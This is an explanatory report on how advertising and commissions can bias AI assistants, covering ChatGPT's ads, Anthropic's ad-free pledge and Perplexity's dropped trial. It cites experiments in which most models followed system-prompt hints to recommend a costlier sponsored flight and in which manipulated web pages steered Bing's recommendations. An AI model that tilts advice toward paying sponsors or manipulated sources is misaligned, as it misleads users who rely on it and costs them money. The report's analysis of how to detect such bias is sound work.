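# Keeping commercial incentives out of AI assistant answers

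## How payment can change what an assistant says

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot are conversational products that answer questions or act for a user. Many people use them without paying, and several companies now sell advertising to help cover the cost. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, according to its help page *Ads in ChatGPT*. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) also lists paid advertisements in Microsoft's Copilot and in Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results. Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of advertisements. Companies can also earn a commission when a user buys something through an assistant.

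The firm that runs an assistant has a conflict of interest because it may gain when an answer favours a sponsor, meaning any company that pays, or would pay, when a user sees, clicks on or buys something. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* gives the example of a traveller who cannot tell whether the assistant recommended an airline because it was the best choice or because the airline pays a kickback. Payment can influence an answer at several stages before the user sees it, and whether a rule can prevent this depends on the stage.

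### From question to answer

Suppose a user asks for a cheap flight to Mumbai. Two flights leave at similar times, one for $600 and one on Airline S for $1,300. Airline S pays a commission on each ticket to the operator, the company that deploys the model in a product. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on this kind of choice, using fare ranges that include these two prices.

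Training starts to shape an assistant's answer long before anyone asks the question. A language model is a program that takes the text so far, computes a probability for each possible next fragment, picks one at random according to those probabilities, and repeats. Training sets those probabilities in two steps. Developers first have the model predict an enormous quantity of existing text, then adjust it by rewarding the kinds of answer that people or automatic graders score highly. Both steps shape what the model tends to write about airlines.

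The model receives the user's question along with other text, starting with the operator's standing instructions, known as the system prompt. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, distinguishes OpenAI's own "system" messages from the "developer" messages of a company that builds on its models. Both take priority over the user's messages in a conflict, and OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know either exists.

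Next the software may retrieve documents, such as fare pages and baggage rules, rank them, and pass the top few to the model. The model may also call a tool, which is an outside program. For example, it can write a request to a flight-search service, then run again with the service's reply added to the conversation. The model then writes a recommendation, and the app displays it, perhaps with a booking button or an advertisement around it.

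### Where a payment can enter

The most obvious place for paid content is next to the answer. ChatGPT shows labeled advertisements below its responses, and OpenAI says they run on separate systems from the chat model, which by default cannot see them. The advertising system uses the conversation to choose an ad, but OpenAI promises that no information passes back to the chat. Under this arrangement, Airline S could buy the space below an answer that names the $600 flight.

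An ad inside the answer is harder to keep separate from the advice, and much depends on whether the answer is written before the ad is added. *PILA* (2026), a paper on inserting ads into model output, compares two methods. In one, a single prompt gives the model both the question and the ad and tells it to answer while "naturally incorporating the provided ad content". In the other, one model answers without any ad and a second model rewrites the answer to include one. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) describes a stricter design that places ready-made ads between the sentences of a finished answer and leaves those sentences unchanged. With this design, the traveller would still read that the $600 flight is cheapest, followed by a sentence from Airline S. With the single prompt, the model has the ad in its input while it chooses a flight, and there is no ad-free version for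 comparison. These are research designs, and as of May 2026, Qiu and Mei knew of no working product whose maker had disclosed an auction for placing sponsored content in generated text.

Payment can also influence an assistant through instructions in its system prompt. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a flight-booking assistant whose system prompt suggested, but did not require, favouring airlines that paid commission. Of 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time, although it cost nearly twice as much. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it will never intentionally use system messages to compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. It encourages other companies that build on its models to follow the principles it sets for its own products, but does not require them to. In one of OpenAI's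 worked examples, a shop instructs its assistant to steer customers towards the shop's products, and OpenAI treats obeying as the correct behaviour. Few customers would object to that from a shop's own assistant, but they would have more reason to object if a travel adviser that looked neutral was favouring airlines for a hidden commission.

Payment can also affect retrieval and ranking, which are harder to see. Qiu and Mei describe a system in which ads share an index with ordinary documents, and a score that reflects the advertiser's bid helps decide which ones reach the model. A partner's data feed could work the same way. If Airline S's fares push the cheaper airline's out of the top few results, the model never receives the $600 fare. It can then summarise its material faithfully and still direct the traveller to the more expensive flight.

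Payment can have a larger effect when an assistant uses tools, because choosing one tool can exclude everything that only another would have found. If the assistant queries Expedia but not Booking.com, a fare listed only on Booking.com cannot appear in the answer, whereas a search engine that demotes a competitor usually still shows it lower down. Payment could also affect the filters and the order of results within the chosen service. Some assistants now make the purchase too. In November, OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026) announced ChatGPT Wallet, which pays for things such as a hotel booking once the user has reviewed the merchant, items, total and card. That review protects against an unwanted charge but would not alert the user to a cheaper option that the search had missed.

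Payment can influence an assistant most deeply through training and the product metrics a company uses to choose which version to release. Suppose a team tests two versions on real users, and one earns more commission because it happens to describe Airline S's legroom before giving the price. If the team picks the version with the higher revenue, it has selected for the bias even though nobody asked for it, and an inspector would find no instruction about Airline S. A target for time spent could do similar damage without favouring any particular sponsor, by rewarding answers that prolong a conversation and make room for more ads.

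OpenAI's Model Spec forbids its models to pursue "revenue or upsell for OpenAI". In 2026, OpenAI described the rule as a commitment about its own intentions too, namely to optimise responses for the user's benefit, and not for revenue or for time on site that does the user no good. The changes listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) for an August update of the Model Spec do not mention revenue. But OpenAI concedes that training can inadvertently teach behaviour that the Model Spec rules out. NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* objects that users have no way to check, because they cannot see the training data or the fine-tuning.

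### Measuring the effect

To say that payment changed the advice is to compare it with the advice the user would otherwise have received. For a sponsor S, the commercial bias of an assistant is:

P(recommend S | S pays) − P(recommend S | S does not pay)

Each P is a probability. Only the payment changes, while everything else, such as the question, the user, and the flights on sale, stays the same. Qiu and Mei define commercial influence in nearly the same way, as the effect of an intervention compared with a baseline without it.

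Suppose the assistant answers the Mumbai question 100 times with the commission in place and recommends Airline S 35 times. Without the commission, it recommends Airline S 20 times out of 100. The commercial bias is 0.35 − 0.20 = 0.15, or 15 percentage points. If every traveller books the recommended flight, and the alternative is always the $600 flight, the commission costs every 100 travellers a total of 15 × $700, or $10,500.

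Commercial bias is different from bad advice. An assistant that recommends the $1,300 flight 90 per cent of the time whether or not Airline S pays gives poor advice, but its commercial bias is zero. When several airlines pay, the measured bias also depends on the baseline. If three airlines pay equal commissions and the effects cancel out, Airline S has gained nothing compared with a world in which nobody pays, but it may have gained a good deal compared with one in which only its rivals pay. Anyone who reports a figure should state which baseline they used.

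Payment can bias an assistant's recommendations without changing how the model writes. Suppose the assistant recommends Airline S 60 per cent of the time after searching with service A and 20 per cent of the time after searching with service B. If it uses each service half the time, the overall rate is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40. If a payment leads it to use service A 90 per cent of the time, the rate rises to 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56, a commercial bias of 16 percentage points. An inspector who looked only at the writing stage would miss this bias, because the model handles each set of search results as before.

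A user cannot tell from a single answer whether payment has changed how often an assistant recommends an airline. In the earlier example, the assistant recommends Airline S 35 per cent of the time if the airline pays and 20 per cent if it does not. A user who thinks the two cases equally likely should, after one recommendation of Airline S, raise their estimate that it pays from 50 to about 64 per cent (35 divided by 55). Even this calculation requires knowing both rates, which users do not. A user who knew that the airline pays still could not tell whether payment caused a particular recommendation, because 20 of every 35 would have been made anyway and nothing in the text distinguishes them from the other 15.

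Ordinary variation between answers is large. *Ask Again* (2026) found that two runs of the same request to an AI search product named a different first item 32 per cent of the time. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product recommendations, found that the average overlap between the products named in repeated runs was only 0.178 for ChatGPT and 0.287 for Gemini. The weighted draw accounts for some of this, but *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) explains that some variation remains even when engineers set the randomness to zero, because of rounding in the arithmetic and the way servers batch requests.

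Asking the same question many times accounts for chance, but it estimates only one of the two probabilities. Estimating the other requires a paired test, which asks the same questions with and without the payment or sponsor instruction. Researchers can run one when they write the model's system prompt themselves, as Wu and colleagues did. An outsider using a finished product usually cannot, because only the company can switch off the commercial arrangement.

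### Four kinds of rule

Broadly, a separation rule is any rule meant to stop payment from affecting content. Prohibition, the bluntest kind, bans the payment. A ban can cover a whole product, as Anthropic's promise about Claude does, or a single feature. For example, Qiu and Mei report that Perplexity says advertisers cannot pay to appear among its related products. Separation in the narrower sense allows the payment but keeps the people or systems that handle it apart from those that produce answers. Disclosure leaves the influence in place and tells the user about the payment, typically with a "Sponsored" label. An outside audit gives an independent party enough access to check whether payment changes the answers.

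| Entry point | Prohibition | Separation | Disclosure | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad beside the answer | Ban ads | Run ads on a system the model cannot see | Label the ad | Compare answers with ads on and off |
| Ad inside the answer | Ban paid insertions | Finish the answer first, then insert the ad | Label the inserted passage | Compare with the ad-free draft |
| System prompt | Ban sponsor instructions | Keep sales staff from writing the prompt | Tell users about the instruction | Read the prompt; run with and without it |
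| Partner's data feed | Ban payment for rank | Keep bids out of the ranking score | Label paid items; omitted items stay invisible | Needs the ranking scores |
| Paid tool results | Ban payment for tool choice or order | Hide commissions from the system that chooses | Name the service and its payment; lost options stay invisible | Needs records of tool calls |
| Training and product metrics | Ban revenue and time-spent targets | Keep revenue data from those who train and select models | A general notice at most | Needs training targets and release records |

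Disclosure works less well towards the bottom of the table, where there is no specific piece of paid content to label. An operator can announce that it earns commission from some airlines, but a traveller still can't tell whether the money changed a particular recommendation. Separation is also weaker there, because a company can put its advertising and its models in different departments and still have one executive who sees both sets of figures and chooses which model to release. Audits become slower and more expensive too. An auditor with access can remove a line from a system prompt in minutes, but removing a revenue target from a model's training means training a second model without it, or else relying on the company's records of what it rewarded.

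Prohibition covers every row in theory, but only for what it defines as payment. It also doesn't cover companies that influence an assistant without paying its maker. Qiu and Mei cite a 2024 experiment by Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr in which manipulated web content made Microsoft's Bing 2.5 times more likely to recommend a particular camera. An assistant without advertising is vulnerable to the same manipulation, and the remedy is to secure what the assistant retrieves.

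American medicine is a useful comparison for all four kinds of rule. Doctors advise patients who cannot easily check the advice, and drug and device companies fund part of doctors' continuing education. The body that accredits the courses has rules meant to keep that funding from influencing their content.

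## ChatGPT's advertisements and the promise of independent answers

OpenAI sells ads in ChatGPT and promises that they won't affect its answers, which makes ChatGPT a large working example of a separation rule. The company once seemed unlikely to sell ads. In May 2024 its chief executive, Sam Altman, called advertising combined with AI "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort", as Deda (2026) recalls in *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*.

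### From a test to 89 countries

On 16 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT. *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) set out five principles for them: mission alignment, answer independence, conversation privacy, choice and control, and long-term value. The test began in the United States on 9 February, for logged-in adults on the Free tier and the $8-a-month Go subscription. Plus, Pro and the business plans still had no ads. Free users could turn ads off in exchange for fewer daily messages.

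OpenAI at first sold the space to a small group of advertisers. On 5 May it began opening Ads Manager, a self-service tool that let any business register, write an ad and run a campaign. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) reported revenue goals of $2.5 billion for 2026 and $100 billion for 2030. Canada, Australia and New Zealand were the first countries outside the United States on OpenAI's list. The United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea had followed by 11 August. *ChatGPT free for everyone but with advertising* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reported a launch in 31 European markets from 24 August.

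A week later, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported annualised advertising revenue of $1 billion, from tens of thousands of advertisers. An annualised rate scales up a recent period, so one month of about $83 million would be enough to produce that figure. By October the ads had reached 89 countries, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026).

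OpenAI has added ad formats as the market has grown. The first ads were sponsored links below the answer. In September OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, which let users who click an ad chat with an agent sponsored by the advertiser. In October it added a visual format, described in *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026), that appears while ChatGPT is generating an image. Most recently, in November, The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reported that advertisers were using the two companies' software to bid and upload ads, while OpenAI's own system kept control of the ads.

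### The promises and their later history

The January principles and the February launch post, *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), contain the promises that matter most for ChatGPT's answers and its users.

| Subject | Promise in January and February | Later history |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Ads are "always clearly labeled as sponsored and visually separated from the organic answer" | Repeated in August; ads now also appear during image generation |
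| Answers | "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" | Repeated in August |
| Privacy | Advertisers get no chats, chat history, memories or personal details, only totals such as views and clicks | Repeated for conversations in August; advertisers can now upload lists of people to target |
| Age | During the test, no ads for users who say they are under 18 or whom OpenAI predicts to be | Still in force |
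| Sensitive topics | During the test, no ads near subjects "like health, mental health or politics" | Some health and finance ads allowed by August |
| Time and revenue | OpenAI does not optimise for time spent, and puts trust and user experience ahead of revenue | Missing from the February post, which otherwise builds on the principles |

OpenAI did not present all of these as permanent. The February post says that independent and unbiased answers, private conversations and meaningful control for users "will always remain true". It describes the rules on age and sensitive topics as part of the test. It also says that OpenAI will add "formats, objectives and buying models" over time, and Battelle (2026), in *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, thought that this sentence left a very large loophole. The new formats have so far kept the label, and the position below the answer was intended only as a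 starting point.

The rule on health has changed the most. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, reported on 12 August that the advertising rules had changed four times since March. Advertisers allowed to promote a health product may still be barred from placing ads beside a medical question, and O'Sullivan reported that the European launch still excluded sensitive conversations. But Deda, whose employer SE Ranking sells search-marketing software, found ads on 28.69 per cent of the healthcare prompts in a large American sample, slightly more than the average for all subjects. All the prompts in that sample were commercial, so some may have been ordinary shopping questions that OpenAI never meant to exclude. Still, the result suggests that the boundary is hard to draw. NYU Stern had asked how a model could reliably identify sensitive topics among billions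 of personal questions.

OpenAI has kept the literal terms of its privacy promise, though targeting has become more personal. 404 Media, a news site, bought its own ads in ChatGPT to see how the system worked. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ads Can Target Users by Email, Phone Number and Android ID* (2026), advertisers can upload email addresses, phone numbers or the advertising identifiers of Android phones, and OpenAI matches them to accounts. OpenAI replied that it needs at least 25,000 matched users before an advertiser can target a list, that advertisers cannot see who matched, and that it usually deletes the files within 24 hours. These uploads do not break the promise, which covers only the information OpenAI gives to advertisers.

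The rule for minors depends on OpenAI knowing or guessing the user's age. Its help page says it uses account information and age prediction "where available", so a minor whose account appears to belong to an adult could presumably still see ads in places without age prediction.

### How ChatGPT selects an ad

If a user on the Free tier asks for a week of quick dinners, a separate system looks for an ad while the chat model writes the recipes. OpenAI described this system in October 2026, and EconoTimes lists the steps.

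The system first turns the conversation into search queries and into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. It compares these with an index of ads and retrieves the close matches, perhaps for meal kits and supermarkets. A language model trained for this task then interprets the conversation and nominates candidate ads. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) adds that the model considers intent over several turns, so an earlier mention of a small kitchen could affect which ads it nominates.

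In its American test, OpenAI chose ads using past chats and past interactions with ads as well as the current conversation. It now says that its use of this history depends on the country and the user's settings. O'Sullivan reported that ads in Europe would at first depend on the topic and intent of the conversation, and that wider personalisation would need consent.

The candidates next pass through checks for eligibility, relevance and likely engagement. Other filters apply the advertiser's targeting and OpenAI's policies, keep campaigns within budget and remove duplicates. An auction then settles which ad appears and at what price. OpenAI calls it a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". In the standard form of such an auction, each ad's score is its bid multiplied by its relevance, and the highest score wins. The winner pays only as much as it needed to bid to stay ahead:

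price = (runner-up's bid × runner-up's relevance) ÷ winner's relevance

Multiplying bid by relevance, a meal-kit company that bids $4 a click with a relevance of 0.9 scores 3.6, and a supermarket that bids $5 with a relevance of 0.6 scores 3.0. The meal-kit company wins and pays 3.0 ÷ 0.9, or about $3.33, for each click. The supermarket could have won by bidding more than $6, so a large enough bid can beat a more relevant ad. OpenAI promised in February to put the most relevant advertiser first, which this scoring does not guarantee. Under either rule, the money should affect only the choice of ad.

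Finally, the system can drop an ad that seems inappropriate or arrives too late. Another model writes a neutral introduction for the ad, and ChatGPT shows both below the recipes. The introduction makes ChatGPT's ads more like those in Microsoft's Copilot. As recently as August, Adblock Plus' *Ads inside AI* (2026) contrasted ChatGPT's plain box with Copilot's practice of writing a sentence that connects the ad to the user's prompt.

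Advertisers can pay per thousand views or per click, and OpenAI suggests a starting bid of $3 to $5 a click. They can also set the system to aim for particular outcomes, such as purchases. Under one such option, the advertiser still pays per click, but the system tries to find the users most likely to buy. To learn who bought, the advertiser can use a Pixel, which is code on its website that reports visits and purchases, or send the same information from its own servers through OpenAI's Conversions API. By the end of August, most campaigns were billed per click or aimed at particular outcomes.

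### Auctions for a place in the text

Researchers have designed auctions that would let advertisers pay to influence the answer itself. Qiu and Mei list several, which differ mainly in what advertisers buy.

Some proposed ad auctions sell influence over the next token, the word or fragment that the model is about to write. In a 2024 design by Duetting and colleagues, the auction combines the probabilities that different advertisers would like the model to use. For example, suppose the model would name Airline S with a probability of 0.20, the airline would like 0.90, and its bid gives it a weight of one quarter. The weighted average is 0.75 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.375, a commercial bias of 17.5 percentage points. A "Sponsored" label would be hard to place because the payment slightly changes the odds of every word rather than inserting a particular sentence. In another 2024 design, by Soumalias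 and colleagues, advertisers state preferences between whole candidate replies. An advertiser might then pay for a more flattering description of a product that the answer would have mentioned anyway.

*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* proposes placing ready-made ads between the sentences of a finished answer, which makes what is being sold much easier to identify. Advertisers bid on broad subjects called genres, such as hotels or airlines, because bidding on individual conversations would be slow and might expose private questions. The platform estimates how well each genre fits each gap between sentences, then values an ad in that gap by multiplying each of its bids by the genre's fit and adding the results. For example, a hotel chain might bid $2 for "hotels" and 50 cents for "airlines". After a sentence about where to stay, with fits of 0.8 and 0.1, its ad is worth $1.65. After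 a sentence about the airport train, with fits of 0.1 and 0.3, it is worth 35 cents.

The auction fills the gaps to maximise total value, and charges each winner for the value the other bidders lose because of its presence. With 100,000 simulated advertisers and 100 gaps, it took about 1.25 seconds on an ordinary laptop, so speed need not prevent a company from using it, but users' attitudes might. In a survey of 48 people that the same researchers ran in April 2025, 64.6 per cent rated ads in model responses unacceptable and 4.2 per cent acceptable. The sample was small, and most participants had yet to see such ads.

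An auditor can compare the gap auction's output with an ad-free answer, but would have to run the model again without the bids to do the same for token bidding. ChatGPT's published design is more cautious than both because its auction places ads in a box outside the answer.

### What outsiders have measured

Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa published the most detailed outside study of ChatGPT's ads, *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, on 5 August 2026. They created 91 simulated accounts to represent people of different incomes and racial or ethnic groups, and used 335 prompts to hold more than 127,000 conversations. They collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, or roughly one ad for every 35 conversations, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. In a later Brookings article, *Understanding the beginning of advertising on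 ChatGPT* (2026), three of the four researchers discussed who sees the ads.

The ads in their sample were clearly separate from the text of the answers, as OpenAI had promised. Most promoted a company rather than a particular product, and retail and information businesses accounted for about 57 per cent. Accounts that represented poorer neighbourhoods received more ads. The odds of seeing an ad fell by about 2 per cent for every additional $1,000 of median household income. If the pattern holds over a difference of $50,000, the richer account's odds are about 36 per cent of the poorer account's (0.98 to the power of 50). The researchers found no statistically significant difference by race, though they cautioned that their sample was too small to settle the matter. They could not say why ad exposure varied with income, but advertisers' targeting or differences in the simulated accounts' conversations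 might explain it.

This was a study of who receives ads, and it included no paired test of the answers.

Deda's study has the same limitation. SE Ranking put 50,006 commercial prompts on 20 subjects to ChatGPT in the United States and found ads on 25.94 per cent of them. The rate is far higher than in the academic study, probably because all the prompts were about things people buy. About one ad in seven was off topic, which suggests the relevance checks were still fairly crude.

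Deda also found that in 96.37 per cent of placements the advertiser was not among the sources that ChatGPT cited in its answer. This counts against the crudest kind of influence, in which buying an ad also secures a citation, but does not rule out a weaker one. The advertiser was cited in the remaining 3.63 per cent, but that figure means little without knowing how often the same companies would be cited if they did not advertise. It would need explaining if their normal rate were 2 per cent, but not if it were 5 per cent.

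The ad blocker Adblock Plus reports that, in its maker's own tests, ChatGPT's answer sometimes recommended a competitor of the company in the ad below it. This too is mildly reassuring, because it shows that ChatGPT doesn't always favour its sponsors. But payment could still influence its recommendations. In the earlier example, an airline's payment raised its share of recommendations from 20 to 35 per cent, yet the assistant still recommended someone else 65 per cent of the time.

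Marketing agencies have made bolder claims on weaker evidence. Seer Interactive's *ChatGPT Changed Their Algorithm 46 Days Before Announcing Ads* argues that the visibility of its clients' brands, and the sources that ChatGPT cited, began to shift on 1 December 2025. The agency calls this a "smoking gun". Something may well have changed, but there are several reasons to doubt that advertising caused it:

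- OpenAI did not begin testing ads until 9 February, ten weeks after the supposed start of the shift.
- On 2 December OpenAI told its staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and to delay advertising, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay*. Ordinary changes to the product could therefore explain most of the period.
- Seer Interactive noticed the pattern in late January and then went back through its records to find where it began. Answers vary so much between runs that a search of this kind will often turn up a date that looks significant.
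- The agency's clients are not a random sample of companies. Evidence of commercial bias would also have to show that companies which later bought ads gained more than similar companies which did not.

OpenAI lets Free users turn ads off, so outsiders could run a better test. A researcher could open many similar accounts, turn ads off in half of them, and ask all of them the same product questions. If both groups use the same model, a difference in the recommendations would suggest that advertising was influencing the answers. By a common rule of thumb, about 140 answers in each group would usually reveal a rise from 20 to 35 per cent in how often a product is recommended, while a rise from 20 to 22 per cent would take about 6,600. A team that can hold 127,000 conversations could collect either number. The test would still miss any bias that entered during training, because accounts with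 and without ads would share it.

### What only OpenAI can check

A user can see whether an ad has a label, where it sits and whether the answer above it praises a rival. The user can also press a button that asks ChatGPT about the ad. According to MediaPost's *Simo*, the model can then see the ad's content, and Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, thinks this "will reinforce neutrality". It may, if the model says so when the product is poor. But the button also puts the advertiser's material into the model's input, so the usual separation between ads and answers doesn't apply to that reply.

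Users cannot see which sources ChatGPT passed over when searching for an answer, or whether a company's spending affected the ranking. OpenAI partly addresses this in its October account, where it says the separation between advertising and answers covers services, models and code, so that a fault on the advertising side does not delay the answer. An engineer with access could confirm the separation by tracing what data each service receives.

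That would leave OpenAI's training targets and product metrics unchecked. Suppose one version of ChatGPT gives firm recommendations and 1 per cent of users click the ad below, while a vaguer version leaves more people undecided and gets clicks from 1.5 per cent. At $3.33 a click, a million answers with ads would earn $33,300 with the first version and $49,950 with the second. Anyone choosing between them who saw those totals would have a reason to prefer the vaguer one. OpenAI's stated principles forbid choosing a model for that reason, and there is no public evidence that it has done so. An auditor would need to know, among other things, who can see the revenue figures.

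The evidence OpenAI has published is about trust. On 26 March, 45 days after the test began, it reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said users rarely dismissed the ads. At the end of August, it said its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience had "remained strong" as the ads spread to other countries. OpenAI did not say in either announcement how it measured trust, how many people it asked or how large a fall it could have detected.

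These figures are useful evidence that the ads have not driven people away or greatly annoyed them, but poor evidence that the answers are independent, because people don't lose trust over problems they haven't noticed. The travellers who overpaid for the flight to Mumbai would have said in a survey that they trusted the assistant as much as before. Trust could also fall without good reason, if users saw a hotel ad below an honest answer about hotels and assumed that the two were connected. OpenAI would have to publish the results of a paired test to support the claim about answers.

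## Assistants that refuse advertising

Anthropic has chosen not to sell ads in Claude. In February 2026, the month ChatGPT's ads began, it published *Claude is a space to think*, which promises that users will not see sponsored links beside their conversations, that advertisers will not influence Claude's answers, and that the answers will not include product placements users did not ask for. The first promise goes further than OpenAI's principles because it rules out even a labelled ad in a separate box.

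Anthropic's pledge still stands. The company filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, found no ad-supported plan or sponsored answers in the filing. Its revenue for the first half of the year came from subscriptions and usage-based fees. Programmatic Spain's *Anthropic mantiene su rechazo a la publicidad* also reported after the filing that Anthropic was still ruling out ads, but said the share sale and the company's large spending commitments might test that position.

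### The argument against ads

Anthropic argues that people reveal more in open-ended conversations with an assistant than in search queries, and says that an "appreciable portion" of conversations with Claude are sensitive or deeply personal. If a user mentions trouble sleeping, an assistant without ads would explore causes such as stress and habits. Ads would also give it a reason to look for a sale. Anthropic accepts that helping the user and making a sale are often compatible, but worries that users could not tell when they weren't. It adds that developers do not yet understand well how training goals shape an assistant's behaviour, so an advertising goal could have unpredictable results.

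Anthropic argues that even ads that stay out of the answer reward a company for keeping people in the app and bringing them back, whereas the most useful conversation may be a short one. It also argues that advertising tends to expand once a company has built it into revenue targets and product plans. Anthropic concedes that ads users choose to see might avoid some of these problems, but it prefers not to start advertising.

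The point about personal conversations is sound, but by itself it supports only a narrower rule that keeps ads away from sensitive subjects. The case for a full ban depends partly on how hard that rule is to apply, as the ads on healthcare prompts in ChatGPT suggest. The argument about time spent depends on how the company sells its ads. An advertiser who pays per click pays nothing extra for a long conversation, although more conversations give the company more chances to show an ad.

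OpenAI loosened several of its early limits on advertising during ChatGPT's first ten months of ads, which partly supports the claim about expansion. But nobody has shown that OpenAI broke its promise about answers.

### What the pledge leaves open

Anthropic wants Claude to handle purchases and bookings from start to finish. It already lets users connect outside products such as Figma, Asana and Canva, and plans to add more. Its principle is that the user, not an advertiser, should start all of these interactions.

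None of the three promises commits Anthropic to refusing a commission from Airline S when a traveller asks Claude to book a flight to Mumbai, even though the traveller started the interaction. A commission would fit badly with the reasoning behind the pledge, since Claude would then be working partly for the airline. Anthropic says that Claude's only incentive today is to give a helpful answer and that the company would "like to preserve that", which is weaker than a promise to take no money from sellers.

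The pledge also does not mention products that other companies build on Anthropic's models. A travel company that deploys a Claude model writes its own system prompt and could use it to ask for sponsored recommendations. Testing is needed to find out whether the model would comply.

### Perplexity's trial

Perplexity, an AI search company, tried advertising and gave it up. In November 2024, it began a US test of sponsored follow-up questions, which appeared alongside the other related questions users could ask next. Indeed and Whole Foods Market were among the first advertisers. According to Search Engine Land's *Perplexity begins testing ads as sponsored follow-up questions*, the company said it wanted to share revenue with publishers and that "subscriptions alone do not generate enough" to sustain this. TechRound quotes its promise that advertisers would not influence "the content of the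 answers". OpenAI made much the same promise 14 months later.

Perplexity's ads business did not grow as planned. Its head of advertising, Taz Patel, joined in December 2024 and wanted ads "truly incorporated into the user flow", according to AdExchanger's *A Peek Behind The Curtain At Perplexity's Nascent But Growing Ads Business*. He left within nine months. In October 2025 Perplexity said it was taking no new advertisers, and by the end of the year it was removing its existing ads. Executives explained the decision publicly on 17 February 2026, telling the Financial Times that they had no plans for more advertising, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Pulling Sponsored Answers From AI Platform*.

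The executives gave trust as their reason. One of them, whom Gizmodo also quotes, said that users must "believe this is the best possible answer" to keep using Perplexity and paying for it. The Decoder's *Perplexity pulls advertising from its search engine, calling itself an "accuracy business"* reports that an executive said ads made users start to question every answer. If so, Perplexity lost trust even though it had promised to keep advertisers out of its answers. OpenAI reported no such loss from its own ads. Neither company has published the data behind its account, so the two accounts are hard to compare.

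Perplexity also had commercial reasons to give up ads. EMARKETER reports that it stopped accepting new advertisers while struggling to make money from AI search, and that it now earns most of its revenue from subscriptions. A company in that position loses little by giving up ads, and may gain something by saying it did so for its users. EMARKETER also cites an Ipsos survey in which 63 per cent of American adults said that ads in AI search results would make them trust the results less. That fits Perplexity's explanation, but people may react to ads differently from how they say they would in a survey.

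Perplexity has not promised to stay free of ads. Search Engine Land's *Perplexity stops testing advertising* says the company could return to ads or might "never ever need to do ads", and The Media Leader's *Will AI companies embrace ad models?* reports only that the company has no plans to run ads "anytime soon".

Perplexity's shopping service shows that a company can refuse commissions and still favour its partners. When the service launched in November 2024, the chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, said that Perplexity would take no cut of sales. But Fortune (2024) reported that shops which joined a free programme and supplied product data would have "increased chances" of a recommendation. Perplexity said that fuller details help it judge whether a product is good and relevant. That is a fair reason, but a better product from a shop outside the programme could still miss out on a recommendation,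 and a rule against payment would not prevent this.

### The interests of a subscription seller

A company that refuses advertising still has an incentive to promote its own products. Anthropic gains when users upgrade, renew or choose its products over a rival's, so if a user asks Claude which assistant to subscribe to, the answer could affect Anthropic's sales. Qiu and Mei treat a platform's favouring of its own products as a separate kind of commercial influence and suggest competition law as the remedy. The usual paired test does not work here because there is no outside payment to remove. A tester could instead give the model descriptions of two products, swap the names of their makers and see whether its preference changes.

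Subscriptions weaken the incentive to prolong conversations. If a subscriber pays $20 a month and each conversation costs the company 10 cents to run, the company keeps $15 after 50 conversations and $5 after 150, so it does best if the subscriber gets good answers quickly and renews. Anthropic has subscribers, but it also has customers who pay by the amount of text the model reads and writes, and for them the incentive reverses because a longer answer earns more.

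A company that sells subscriptions may also be tempted to exaggerate what they include. Some subscribers have sued Anthropic over its claim that Claude Max, a top-tier plan, offers "5x or 20x more usage". *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says* (Constantin, 2026) reported in November that a US judge had let key claims proceed and dismissed others. Anthropic argues that the subscribers ignore what its promises actually state, according to Law360's *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates*. The court has not decided who is right, and the case concerns Anthropic's marketing, not Claude's answers.

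Rijo points out that Google and Amazon, which run two of the world's largest advertising businesses, own stakes in Anthropic, supply its computing power and resell its models. The three promises would not cover a bias towards Google's or Amazon's cloud services, though there is no evidence that Claude has such a bias.

The pledge is good marketing. It sets Claude apart from a rival and costs Anthropic little for now, since the company already earns its money in other ways. This doesn't weaken Anthropic's argument, but it makes the pledge weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if refusing ads became expensive.

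### What would make the pledge binding

Anthropic says that if it needs to revisit its ad-free approach, it will be "transparent about our reasons". The promise therefore gives users some protection against secret advertising, but not against announced advertising. Anthropic would risk a lawsuit for deception if it sold hidden placements while calling Claude ad-free, but users would have a much weaker complaint if it announced the change first.

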